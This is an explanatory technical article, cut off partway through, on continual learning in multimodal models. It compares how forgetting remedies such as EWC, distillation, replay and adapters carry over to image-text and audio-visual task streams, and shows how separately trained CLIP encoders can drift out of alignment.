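# Continual Learning with Multimodal Inputs: Why Methods Built for One Modality Do Not Transfer Directly

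## Background: forgetting, its standard remedies and how multimodal models are built

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Neural networks trained this way tend to get worse at earlier tasks as they learn new ones. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is abrupt and nearly total. Most remedies were developed for models trained on images alone or text alone. Multimodal continual learning is the same problem for models that take in several modalities, or kinds of data, such as images, text, audio or video.

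A network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the current data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, traced forgetting to changes in the weights that matter for an old task as the network learns a new one. The loss on the new data does not measure the resulting errors on the old task. If data from every task were available at once, the network could train on all of it mixed together. This is called joint training, and it is the usual upper reference in experiments. The usual lower baseline is sequential fine-tuning, where the network trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting.

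### Colour questions, then counting questions

In *Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually*, Nikandrou, Yu and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model that answers questions about photographs forgets when it learns a new type of question. They took a model already trained on paired images and text, fine-tuned it on colour questions ("What colour is the bus?") and then trained it for 400 steps on counting questions ("How many buses are there?"). Its accuracy on colour questions fell by 99.65% of its earlier value. When they reversed the order, accuracy on counting questions fell by 99.68%.

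Changes in the photographs caused less forgetting than changes in question type. When the same team split the tasks by what the photographs show (animals, food, sports and so on) and left the question types mixed, no pair of tasks produced a drop much above 18%. Colour and counting differ most in their answers. The colour questions had 92 possible answers and the counting questions 42, and one would expect almost no overlap between them. After 400 training steps on counting, a model answers with numbers. In one example from the study, a model late in the sequence answers "one" when asked what kind of bird a picture shows. Across pairs of tasks, forgetting was more closely related to the distance between answer distributions than to the distance between images or between questions.

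In an image-only stream, a new task nearly always means new pictures. With two modalities, the pictures can stay the same while the questions change, or vice versa, and in some streams a whole modality appears or drops out.

### Four standard remedies

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, penalises changes to important weights. During training on a new task the loss becomes

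$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value after the old tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old tasks count. One can picture a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with its own stiffness $F_i$. The separate stiffnesses are the whole idea. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every weight the same stiffness, in tests on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, the network kept more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly.

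The stiffness comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each weight:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^{2}\right]$$

To compute the Fisher information for weight $i$, we feed in an old example, draw an answer from the model's own output distribution, and measure how strongly a small change in the weight alters the log-probability of that answer. We then square the result and average over answers and examples. Implementations take shortcuts in this computation, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) showed that these affect the results. On an image benchmark of five two-class tasks, final accuracy was 84.91% with the exact computation, 83.38% with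 the shortcut common in popular software libraries, and 69.53% with no protection. On an easier benchmark the best accuracies barely differed, but the shortcut needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger. A weak EWC result may therefore be due as much to the implementation as to the method.

EWC assumes that each weight has a fixed importance, measurable on old data, regardless of the other weights' values. The full Fisher matrix also describes how weights interact, but EWC keeps only its diagonal. This assumption looks doubtful for a model that compares an image's vector with a caption's vector, because the harm from a shift in the image vector depends on whether the caption vector shifted too. EWC's formula also requires a probability for each answer given an input, and some multimodal models have no fixed list of answers.

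Distillation protects outputs instead of weights. It trains the current model to reproduce the outputs or internal features of an earlier copy. The classic version is Learning without Forgetting (LwF), from Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*. Before training on a new task, one runs the old model on the new task's images and records the probabilities it gives to the old labels. Training then minimises the ordinary loss on the new labels plus a term that holds the old outputs near the record:

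$$L_{\text{old}}=-\sum_i y'_i\log\hat y'_i,\qquad y'_i=\frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $y$ is the recorded distribution and $\hat y$ the current one, with the same transformation applied to both. Li and Hoiem set the temperature $T$ to 2, which gives small probabilities more weight. Recorded values of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the new model must also match the old one's ranking of the unlikely labels.

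LwF needs no old data, but it assumes that new inputs resemble old ones closely enough for the old model's outputs on them to be informative. Li and Hoiem acknowledged that new images may sample the old domain poorly, and *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) ties the method's benefit to visual similarity between tasks. The question-answering results suggest that visual similarity is not enough. Nikandrou and colleagues trained a pretrained model on five question types in sequence, and the average image vectors of those tasks were nearly identical. LwF still ended at 46.61% accuracy, no better than sequential fine-tuning at 48.81%. They attribute the failure to noisy targets, since a model trained only on questions about colour produces no useful targets for questions that ask "How many?"

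Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into training on the current one. The basic form keeps a small random sample from each task in a memory and draws training batches from both the memory and the new data. If the memory holds $M$ examples divided evenly among $T$ tasks, each task can store $M/T$ examples. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) instead uses the memory to check each training step. If a proposed update would, to first order, increase the loss on any earlier task's stored examples, the method replaces it with the nearest update that would not.

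Plain replay has done well on questions about images. In *Psycholinguistics meets Continual Learning*, Greco, Plank and colleagues (2019) trained a model on questions about an object's attributes and then on yes/no comparisons between objects. After the second task, accuracy on the attribute questions was 0.00 with sequential fine-tuning, 0.25 with EWC and 0.75 with replay, compared with 0.81 for joint training. In the reverse order, however, accuracy on the yes/no questions fell to about chance (0.51) with replay and to zero with EWC. In the five-task sequence of Nikandrou and colleagues, replay with 500 stored examples per old task reached a final accuracy of 69.18%, compared with 72.54% for joint training. A variant of the gradient check that needs less computation reached 68.30%.

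Replay assumes that a few stored examples can represent the rest and that it is obvious what to store. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is the image and its label, but for a model that learns from image-text pairs, an image without its text may be of little use. Nikandrou and colleagues also tried storing only the old questions, pairing them with new photographs that contained the same kind of object and using the old model to answer them. This roughly matched ordinary replay for three tasks and then fell behind, probably because errors in the old model's answers accumulated.

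The remaining family of methods freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of new parameters for each task. An adapter is a small trainable module inside the frozen model. LoRA, the most common kind, keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a low-rank update $BA$, so the layer uses $W+BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 768-by-768 matrix and $r=8$, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. A learned prompt, which is smaller still, is a set of trainable vectors added to the model's input to steer it towards a task.

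*TASSO* (Sun, Barbato and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a higher LoRA rank, which makes the added module larger, improved learning of the new task but increased forgetting, while a lower rank did the reverse. Modules can also interfere with each other when several act on the same layer. *Continual Learning for VLMs* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of vision-language models, describes one remedy, O-LoRA, which constrains the updates of different tasks to orthogonal directions.

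If every task has its own module, learning a new task cannot overwrite what the model stored for earlier ones. The difficulty is then choosing the right module at test time. In *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this choice a key challenge for the whole family of methods. Methods that choose the module from the input assume that the input identifies the task. This often holds for images, since photographs of aircraft look different from photographs of flowers. But a photograph of a bus fits a task about colour and a task about counting equally well.

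### Three ways to build a multimodal model

How much a remedy has to change depends on where in the model the modalities meet. The three common designs differ on exactly this.

A dual encoder has one network per modality. Each turns its input into a vector, and training places matching inputs close together. The best-known example is CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). A training batch holds $N$ images with their captions, which gives $N$ true pairs and $N^2-N$ false ones. Training raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the false ones through a contrastive loss known as InfoNCE. For image vectors $u_i$ and text vectors $v_i$, the image-to-text half is

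$$L_{\text{img}\to\text{txt}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\text{sim}(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}$$

with a learned temperature $\tau$. The text-to-image half swaps the roles, and the total loss, as *Generative Models* (2026) sets out, is the average of the two. Each half is an ordinary classification problem in which the "classes" are the other items in the batch.

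A small change in similarity can greatly change the model's output. Suppose an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with each of two others, and $\tau$ is 0.01. The model then gives the right caption a probability above 0.999. If the similarity with the right caption falls to 0.2, the probability falls to one third. The match between the two encoders' vector spaces, called encoder alignment here (unrelated to aligning AI with human values), allows CLIP to classify images with no further training. One writes a short caption for each class, encodes the captions and picks the one nearest to the image. Later training can damage encoder alignment if the encoders drift apart.

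*How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* (2021) calls this a "shallow-interaction design", since the two sides meet only in a dot product at the end. A fusion model brings them together much earlier, in shared layers that process tokens (the small units into which a model divides its input) from both modalities. The usual mechanism is attention,

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

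in which each token forms a query, compares it with the keys of other tokens and takes a weighted average of their values. In cross-attention the queries come from one modality, say the words of a question, and the keys and values from the other. Some fusion models skip the distinction and put word tokens and image tokens through the same layers from the start. UNITER and ViLT, the two models that Nikandrou and colleagues tested, work this way. UNITER receives descriptions of image regions from a frozen object detector, whereas ViLT takes in patches of the image directly.

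A multimodal language model is built on a language model that already works on text. An image encoder turns a picture into features, and a small network called a projector maps those features into the language model's input space, where they act as extra tokens beside the words. The projector may be a couple of simple layers or a small transformer. It handles only images, but the language model must be able to use its output, so the two depend on each other even when just one is being trained. Each training example consists of an image, an instruction and an answer.

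| Design | Serves images only | Serves text only | Where the modalities meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | Image encoder | Text encoder | The common vector space; the encoders share no layers |
| Fusion model | Image input layers | Word input layers | Attention layers with shared weights |
| Multimodal language model | Image encoder and projector | Word input layer | The language model's own layers |

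In a dual encoder, protecting each network separately may not preserve the relation between them. In the other two designs, a training step on images can change weights that are also used for text.

### Measuring what survives

Nearly every measure in this field is computed from one table of accuracies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed filling it in by testing the model on every task after each stage of training. The entry $a_{k,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$. The figures below are invented and describe a pretrained model that learns to answer questions about colour, then counting, then actions.

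| Accuracy (%) | Colour | Counting | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of the tasks | 25 | 12 | 40 |
| After colour | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| After counting | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| After actions | 35 | 40 | 70 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, $(35+40+70)/3 = 48.3$. Forgetting, as Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, defined it, takes the best accuracy a task had at any earlier stage, subtracts its accuracy now, and averages over all tasks but the last:

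$$F_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T}a_{l,j}-a_{T,j}\right)$$

Colour has lost $80-35=45$ points and counting $60-40=20$, so forgetting is 32.5.

Backward transfer, introduced by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, is the final accuracy on each task minus the accuracy right after training on that task, $a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}$. Here it is −32.5, the negative of the forgetting score, because accuracy on each task peaked right after its own training. The two measures differ in size when accuracy peaks later. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task whose accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8 and then to 0.6 and 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, while backward transfer is −0.2, measured from the initial 0.7.

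Papers also use the same name for different measures of forgetting, so their scores are comparable only if the formulas match. Sun and colleagues measure catastrophic forgetting by the largest drop in a task's score during training. In the table above, that would be 60 points for colour, which later recovered a little, and the average would be 40 instead of 32.5.

Continual learning can also reduce a pretrained model's zero-shot ability, which is its performance on tasks it was never specifically trained for. This decline is called zero-shot degradation. Sun and colleagues measure it by finding the largest drop on each task, relative to the pretrained model, before the model is trained on that task, and then averaging these drops. For example, a drop from 12 to 10 on counting and from 40 to 25 on actions gives an average of 8.5. Guo, Zeng and colleagues report the remaining performance instead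 of the drop, so higher is better on their measure.

Retrieval, in which a model ranks a set of captions for a given image or a set of images for a given caption, needs its own score. Recall at 1 is the share of queries for which the top-ranked item is a correct match. It depends heavily on the size of the set, since a random pick succeeds one time in five among five candidates and one time in a thousand among a thousand. Retrieval scores can also show damage that classification can miss. Liu and colleagues point to studies in which retrieval fell sharply while single-modality classification held steady.

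Low forgetting alone is weak evidence that a method works, because a model cannot forget a task it never learned. When Nikandrou and colleagues trained from scratch on the five question types, EWC forgot less than the gradient-check method (backward transfer of −15.35 against −18.31), but its final accuracy was far lower (36.77% against 50.73%). EWC's penalty was so strong that the model struggled to learn the new tasks.

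### The case that multimodal streams need more

*Recent Advances of Multimodal Continual Learning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, argues that multimodal continual learning "goes beyond a simple stacking" of single-modality methods, which often perform poorly on it. Besides forgetting, the survey lists imbalance between modalities, complex interactions between them, high computational demands and the loss of pretrained zero-shot ability. Liu and colleagues single out drift between image and text vectors, interference in shared layers and the erosion of zero-shot ability.

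Those lists make a persuasive case for what can go wrong but give less evidence of how often it does. On the question-answering sequence, ordinary replay came within four points of joint training without any special handling of the two modalities. Sarfraz, Zonooz and Arani (2025) found in *Beyond Unimodal Learning* that complementary information from several modalities can even reduce forgetting.

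## What happens when single-modality methods are applied unchanged

Yu and colleagues cite three experimental studies to support their claim that single-modality methods forget severely on multimodal streams. In one, by Greco, Plank and colleagues, plain replay came close to joint training in one task order and failed in the other. Another covers activity recognition in first-person recordings. The third is CLiMB, a benchmark that tests six training methods on the same four image-and-text tasks.

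### Four image-and-text tasks in a row

Srinivasan, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *CLiMB*, started from a pretrained ViLT, the fusion model that puts words and image patches through the same layers. They trained it on four tasks in this order:

- VQAv2: answer a question about a photograph, choosing from 3,129 possible answers.
- NLVR2: judge whether a statement about two images is true.
- SNLI-VE: decide whether an image entails a sentence, contradicts it or does neither.
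- VCR: pick one of four answers to a question about a scene.

Each task had its own output layer, and the model always knew which task it faced.

The baseline was sequential fine-tuning. One method froze all the shared layers, and another froze only the bottom nine of twelve. Replay stored a random 1% of each task's examples and took one training step on them after every 100 ordinary steps. The fifth method was elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The sixth method froze ViLT and trained a new set of adapters for each task, adding 3–4% to the parameters each time.

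Raw accuracy drops would mislead here, because guessing scores 50% on NLVR2 and practically nothing on VQAv2. The team therefore measured forgetting as the share of above-chance accuracy that a task loses:

$$\text{forgetting}=\frac{S_{\text{then}}-S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{then}}-S_{\text{chance}}}$$

Under sequential fine-tuning, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 67.79% right after the model trained on it to 24.47% at the end of the task sequence. Taking chance accuracy as zero, the model lost 43.32 points, or 63.9% of its original accuracy.

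| Forgetting (%) | VQAv2, after three tasks | NLVR2, after three tasks | VQAv2, after all four | NLVR2, after all four | SNLI-VE, after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 39.3 | 43.8 | 63.9 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
| Bottom nine layers frozen | 21.4 | 29.3 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 35.0 |
| EWC | 31.5 | 25.7 | 65.3 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| Replay | 13.0 | 17.1 | 43.6 | 78.3 | 33.5 |
| Adapters | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

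Among the methods that update shared weights, replay retained the most performance on earlier tasks. EWC helped only slightly, and by the end, performance on VQAv2 had dropped marginally more with EWC than with no protection. That difference means little, since the team ran each setting once.

Replay worked well until the model was trained on VCR, after which accuracy on NLVR2 fell to 55.04%, five points above chance. VCR's questions refer to particular people and objects, which the dataset marks with boxes, but ViLT cannot take boxes as input. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore drew the boxes onto the images in colour and put names in the text, so that "Casey", for example, always meant the person in the green box. They suspect that these altered images caused the drop. If they are right, replay had worked through two changes of task but failed when the input format of one modality changed.

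Adapters avoided forgetting by construction. The usual difficulty of choosing the right module did not arise, because CLiMB supplies the task's identity.

### Learning the later tasks

CLiMB also measures whether earlier training helps or hinders a new task. It compares the new task's score with the score that a fresh copy of ViLT reaches when trained on that task directly:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{S_{\text{sequence}}-S_{\text{direct}}}{S_{\text{direct}}-S_{\text{chance}}}$$

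With EWC, the model reached 74.38% on SNLI-VE, its third task. Direct training gives 76.31%, and chance is 33.33%. Transfer is therefore

$$\frac{74.38-76.31}{76.31-33.33}=\frac{-1.93}{42.98}\approx-4.5\%$$

The two earlier tasks cost the model about a twentieth of what it would otherwise have learned.

Most methods showed this pattern, and it grew stronger along the sequence. With sequential fine-tuning, transfer fell from −1.8% on the second task to −5.1% on the fourth. Replay protected old tasks but did not make new ones much easier to learn, and its transfer fell from +0.6% to −4.5%. With adapters, transfer was +2.6% on the second task and within about half a point of zero on the last two. Freezing all the shared layers prevented forgetting too, but transfer on VCR was −53.5%, because a new output layer alone could not learn the task.

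Apart from that extreme case, these losses are small compared with the forgetting. On VCR, sequential fine-tuning reached 59.47%, against 61.31% with direct training. Srinivasan and colleagues think the model was losing pretrained knowledge that would have helped it learn, and their tests with small training sets fit that explanation. The original ViLT reached 65% accuracy on the thousand classes of ImageNet after seeing 16 pictures per class, each paired with the sentence "This is an image". Copies trained on the task sequence generally did worse, and freezing the bottom nine layers preserved accuracy best. On text-only tasks, even the original ViLT often did little better than guessing, so those tests are weak evidence of how continual learning affected its language ability.

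CLiMB shows that unchanged methods have trouble with this stream, but it cannot show that having two modalities is the reason. Showing that would require running the same methods on a single-modality sequence and finding that they do better.

### The same methods on images alone

Cai and Rostami (2024), in *Dynamic Transformer Architecture for Continual Learning of Multimodal Tasks*, made a comparison of this kind, also using ViLT, on five tasks: NLVR2 and SNLI-VE again, plus the question-answering sets COCOQA, GQA and OKVQA. Replay stored 5% of each task's examples. They tried four task orders. The figures below show forgetting, by CLiMB's measure, averaged over the first four tasks at the end of each sequence. TAM-CL, in the last column, is their own method.

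| Task order | Fine-tuning | EWC | Replay | TAM-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOQA, NLVR2, OKVQA, SNLI-VE, GQA | 61.9 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 17.4 |
| COCOQA, NLVR2, SNLI-VE, OKVQA, GQA | 44.4 | 42.3 | 32.1 | 23.7 |
| GQA, COCOQA, OKVQA, SNLI-VE, NLVR2 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 16.6 | 13.7 |
| COCOQA, GQA, SNLI-VE, OKVQA, NLVR2 | 64.3 | 66.8 | 18.1 | 13.3 |

EWC nearly matched replay in the first task order but did not help in the last two. Both of those orders end with NLVR2, the only task that gives the model two images at once. Cai and Rostami suggest that training on this format moves the weights far from their values after the other tasks. Replay handled the two-image format easily, unlike the drawn boxes in CLiMB, but it also had a larger memory.

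Some of the "forgotten" ability was still in the model. In the second task order, the plainly fine-tuned model had lost 74.8% of its above-chance accuracy on COCOQA after NLVR2, and 62.5% after SNLI-VE. After it trained on OKVQA, another question-answering task, the loss shrank to 19.2% without any stored examples. A model that had erased COCOQA could hardly have recovered this much from a different dataset. It seems more likely that training on true-or-false and entailment judgements had made the question-answering ability inaccessible, and that training on more questions restored access to it.

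Cai and Rostami then ran three image-only tasks in sequence (recognising objects, species and places). Final average accuracy was 51.1% with fine-tuning, 51.5% with EWC and 54.6% with replay. EWC barely helped here either, so its weak results on image-text tasks are poor evidence that multimodal data causes the failure. Cai and Rostami attribute it to the architecture, arguing that a large transformer spreads learned information over most of its weights, so protecting the important ones leaves too little room to learn. The settings may also matter. Srinivasan and colleagues multiplied the EWC penalty by 100 and Cai and Rostami by 0.1, and van de Ven's results show that the best multiplier depends heavily on how one computes the Fisher information.

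The experiments also included a text-only sequence, but it can't show how well the methods prevent forgetting, because there was almost nothing to forget. Its three tasks offer five, two and four possible answers, and every method finished close to chance accuracy (20%, 50% and 25%).

DyTox, an image classification method that gives each task its own learned vector, is a better case for non-transfer. On the image-only sequence it averaged 54.9%, slightly ahead of replay. On the first image-text order in the table it averaged 42.0%, about the same as fine-tuning at 41.7%, while replay reached 49.0%. DyTox mainly had trouble learning new tasks. Right after training on GQA, it scored 11.1% on that task, while every other method scored about 50%. Yet it reached 56.8% on GQA when that task came first. This suggests that DyTox can learn image-text questions, but in most orders it preserved earlier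 tasks so strongly that it hardly learned the harder new ones.

### What TAM-CL adds

TAM-CL builds on the same idea as DyTox. It adds one attention layer after ViLT's shared layers. The layer's query is a learned vector for the current task, its keys and values come from the combined image-text features, and its output goes to that task's classifier. Like CLiMB, the method requires the task's identity at test time. During training, distillation keeps the output of the last shared layer close to that of the previous copy of the model, replay reuses old examples, and another loss term keeps the task vectors distinct.

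None of these parts addresses the relation between image and text. Replay also reduces forgetting the most. In a separate test that removed one component at a time, average forgetting rose from 32.5% for the full method to 39.1% without distillation and 61.6% without replay. TAM-CL also had the best average on the image-only sequence, at 55.7%. Its results therefore support combining existing remedies, but give little support to the view that multimodal models need a different kind of remedy.

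### Sound and vision together

Pian, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-Visual Class-Incremental Learning*, tested whether a second modality makes the problem harder. In class-incremental learning, each step brings new classes, and the model must choose among all the classes seen so far without being told which step an input belongs to. They split three datasets of ten-second videos into such steps: AVE (28 event classes in four steps), Kinetics-Sounds (30 human action classes in five steps) and VGGSound100 (100 classes in ten steps). They froze the pretrained audio and video encoders and trained only the attention layer, the fusion layer and the classifier on top.

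They ran existing methods on sound alone, on video alone and on both. Besides LwF, they tested iCaRL, SS-IL and AFC, which are image-classification methods that combine a small memory with distillation. The table gives accuracy on AVE for all classes seen so far, averaged over the four steps. It shows only one of the two versions of iCaRL and one of the two versions of AFC.

| Mean accuracy (%) | Sound | Video | Both |
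|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 38.4 | 35.7 | 42.4 |
| LwF | 51.9 | 50.1 | 58.1 |
| SS-IL | 53.8 | 52.1 | 61.9 |
| iCaRL | 56.2 | 55.1 | 65.9 |
| AFC | 55.3 | 58.7 | 68.5 |
| Joint training | 63.7 | 61.6 | 76.9 |

Every method was more accurate with both modalities than with either alone, on all three datasets, so adding a second modality does not always make unchanged methods break down. LwF, which has no memory of old examples, beat fine-tuning by over 15 points, though it had done no better than fine-tuning on the question-answering tasks of Nikandrou and colleagues. The likely reason is that a model trained on some sounds and scenes gives informative distillation targets for new clips, while a model trained on colour questions does not give informative targets for counting questions.

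The higher accuracy does not show that the models forgot less, because joint training improved even more from the second modality. SS-IL finished 9.9 points below joint training with sound alone and 14.9 points below it with both modalities. The gap also widened for every other method and on every dataset, even when compared with the better single modality. In relative terms, the change can disappear. On VGGSound100, SS-IL reached 87% of the joint-training score with sound and 88% with both. The second modality clearly gave these models more useful information, but the unchanged methods often failed to keep all of the extra benefit. Pian and colleagues do not report single-modality forgetting scores, which would show whether adding a modality reduced forgetting.

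### Protecting the link between sound and picture

The paper's own method, AV-CIL, is designed to recover that lost benefit. It uses distillation of the old model's outputs and a loss that stops new classes from pushing down the scores of old ones, both taken from earlier work. It then adds terms for the relation between sound and picture.

AV-CIL's first loss term is a contrastive loss of the same form as CLIP's, which matches each clip's audio vector with its own video vector. The second pulls together audio and video vectors from any two clips of the same class. The third preserves the model's attention, which uses the sound to determine which regions and moments of the video count most. In an example from Pian and colleagues, the model first attends to a guitarist's hand on the strings, but attends elsewhere after learning more classes. AV-CIL therefore trains the current model's attention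 maps to match the previous model's on stored examples.

On AVE, the base techniques alone gave 62.2%. Adding the clip-level contrastive loss raised this to 68.4%, while attention distillation on its own gave only 63.5%. Using both gave 72.4%. The full method, AV-CIL, reached 74.0%, compared with 68.5% for the best unchanged method. On the other two datasets, AV-CIL beat the best unchanged method by more than three points.

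This is better evidence for multimodal remedies than anything in CLiMB or TAM-CL, because the added terms act on the relation between the modalities and the ablation isolates their effect. But its scope is narrow, because both encoders were frozen and only the layers that combine their outputs could forget.

### Larger encoders

*Generalizing Multimodal Foundational Models in Context-Driven Class Incremental Learning* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeats the audio-visual setup with the frozen encoders of three much larger models (SAM-Audio, ImageBind and Qwen2.5-Omni). Its method lets each video frame attend to the sound and distils both the combined features and the final outputs.

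With the Qwen encoders, mean accuracy on AVE was 67.8% from sound, 69.8% from video and 86.1% from both. The larger gain with SAM-Audio, where the figures were 30.8%, 39.0% and 88.7%, is hard to take at face value because Pian and colleagues got above 50% from one modality on the same dataset with older encoders and off-the-shelf methods. The single-modality versions here were probably poor, which inflates the apparent benefit of combining sound and video. The Qwen comparison is more believable, but both comparisons cover only accuracy and only the team's own method.

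Strong encoders did not remove the need for a continual-learning method. Gupta and colleagues trained a plain linear classifier on the joined audio and video features, one task after another, with no distillation. Using ImageBind features, it averaged 80.2% on AVE, compared with 85.8% for AV-CIL and 91.5% for their own method on the same features. The classifier's forgetting was mild, between 3 and 9 points across all encoders and datasets. With ImageBind features, it outscored AV-CIL with the older encoders on AVE, but not on the other two datasets.

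Ordinary distillation also worked well on the combined features. With ImageBind on AVE, the attention module trained without distillation reached 86.6% accuracy, with 3.2 points of forgetting. Distilling both features and outputs raised accuracy to 91.5% and reduced forgetting to 0.5 points.

### Reports that more modalities make things worse

Yu and colleagues, however, write that a model can do worse with several modalities than with one. In the first of the four papers they cite, Sarfraz and colleagues report the opposite as their main finding, that combining modalities considerably reduced forgetting. They explain that a model with several views of the same thing relies less on the quirks of any one modality. They also observed that some modalities withstand a shift in the data better than others, which suggests that a less robust modality could sometimes worsen the results from a more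 robust one. This does not show that extra modalities hurt in general.

The other three papers all study activity recognition in first-person recordings, and at least two combine video with readings from body-worn motion sensors. Unlike the data in the audio-visual experiments, these readings record the wearer's movements and not the scene. The survey attributes the failure to imbalance. The modality that learns fastest dominates training and leaves the other undertrained, so the combined model can perform worse than the better modality alone. Yu and colleagues add that some fusion methods suit continual learning worse than others. They do not separate the effects of the sensor data, the fusion method and the imbalance, so the reports show that the failure can happen without showing which of these causes it.

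A second modality seems to help more than it hurts, at least when it adds information about the same event. The evidence that it improves accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces forgetting, which comes largely from Sarfraz and colleagues.

### Which methods carry over

The table sorts the methods by how well they worked without changes for multimodal data. It covers models that combine the modalities in trained layers. With a dual encoder such as CLIP, image-only methods must also preserve abilities the model had before its first task.

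| Family | Carries over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Well | Stored examples keep image and text together. Protection weakens sharply when a new task changes the look of the input, as VCR did. |
| Separate adapters | Well | The model must know which task it faces. Tasks cannot learn from one another. |
| Distillation | Partly | Works for new audio-visual classes on frozen encoders. Failed when the type of question changed. |
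| Freezing lower layers | Partly | Reduces some forgetting and preserves pretrained image features, but makes an unusual new task harder to learn. |
| Weight penalties such as EWC | Badly | Helped clearly in one of four task orders. Almost as little use on images alone. |
| Task vectors designed for images (DyTox) | Badly | Retains old tasks fairly well but often fails to learn hard question-answering tasks later in the sequence. |

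## How separately trained encoders drift apart

The encoders in the audio-visual experiments were frozen, so they could not drift. Continual training of a dual encoder such as CLIP changes both encoders. Each can keep its own inputs well organised even as the embeddings of images and their captions stop matching.

### Two images, two captions and one rotation

Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions, so each is a direction on a circle. Image a points at 0 degrees and its caption, text a, at 20. Image b points at 60 degrees and text b at 80. Each image lies 20 degrees from its own caption and at least 40 from the other, so retrieval works both from image to text and from text to image.

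If training rotates both encoders by 40 degrees, the angles between the four vectors stay the same, so retrieval does not change. If it rotates only the text encoder by 40 degrees, text a moves to 60 and text b to 120. Text a now lies exactly on image b, so each retrieves the other instead of its correct match. The other two queries still succeed, so recall at 1 falls from 100% to 50% in both directions.

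| Cosine similarity | Before | After rotating only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Image a and text a (true pair) | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Image b and text b (true pair) | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Image a and text b (false pair) | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| Image b and text a (false pair) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Image a and image b | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Text a and text b | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two rows show why the damage is easy to overlook. The distances between images are the same as before, and so are the distances between texts. A new classifier trained on the text vectors alone would therefore work as well as ever.

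The same holds in any number of dimensions. If training rotates the image vectors $u$ by $R_I$ and the text vectors $v$ by $R_T$, the similarity of a pair becomes

$$(R_I u)\cdot(R_T v)=u^{\top}R_I^{\top}R_T\,v$$

Only the relative rotation $R_I^{\top}R_T$ affects the result, so equal rotations cancel out. Its direction matters as well as its size. In the example, rotating the text forwards by more than 10 degrees causes errors, but rotating it backwards by 40 degrees causes none, because text a ends up 20 degrees on the other side of image a. A real test set has thousands of captions close together, so the embeddings can rotate much less before errors appear.

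### Which safeguards miss the damage

Some forms of distillation preserve relations within a modality by penalizing the new encoder if the similarities among a batch of images differ from those in the old encoder. In the example, those similarities stay at 0.50 throughout, so the penalty is zero and does not prevent the rotation. Adding the same penalty to the text encoder would not help, since the similarities among texts have not changed either.

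Distillation that penalizes changes in each encoder's absolute outputs limits the drift between them. If no image vector and no text vector moves by more than 5 degrees, no angle between an image and a text can change by more than 10. But the penalty also slows learning, because it resists a harmless rotation shared by both encoders as strongly as a harmful one that differs between them, along with any other rearrangement the new data might require. Freezing both encoders is the extreme version. EWC restrains the outputs only indirectly, through the weights.

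Ideally, the penalty would depend only on how the encoders move relative to each other, which requires comparing images with texts.

### CLIP trained on COCO, then on Flickr30K

Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of drift in a real model in *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information*. They trained a small CLIP model from scratch on about 80,000 captioned photographs from COCO. They then split Flickr30K, a similar dataset of 30,000 images, into five random parts and continued training the model on one part after another, with no access to earlier data.

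On COCO's 5,000 test images, image-to-text recall at 1 fell from 14.7% to 6.1%, and text-to-image recall fell from 10.6% to 4.7%. Joint training on both datasets reached 16.1% and 11.7%, respectively. Sequential training also did worse on Flickr30K, ending at 20.6% image-to-text recall, compared with 30.1% for joint training.

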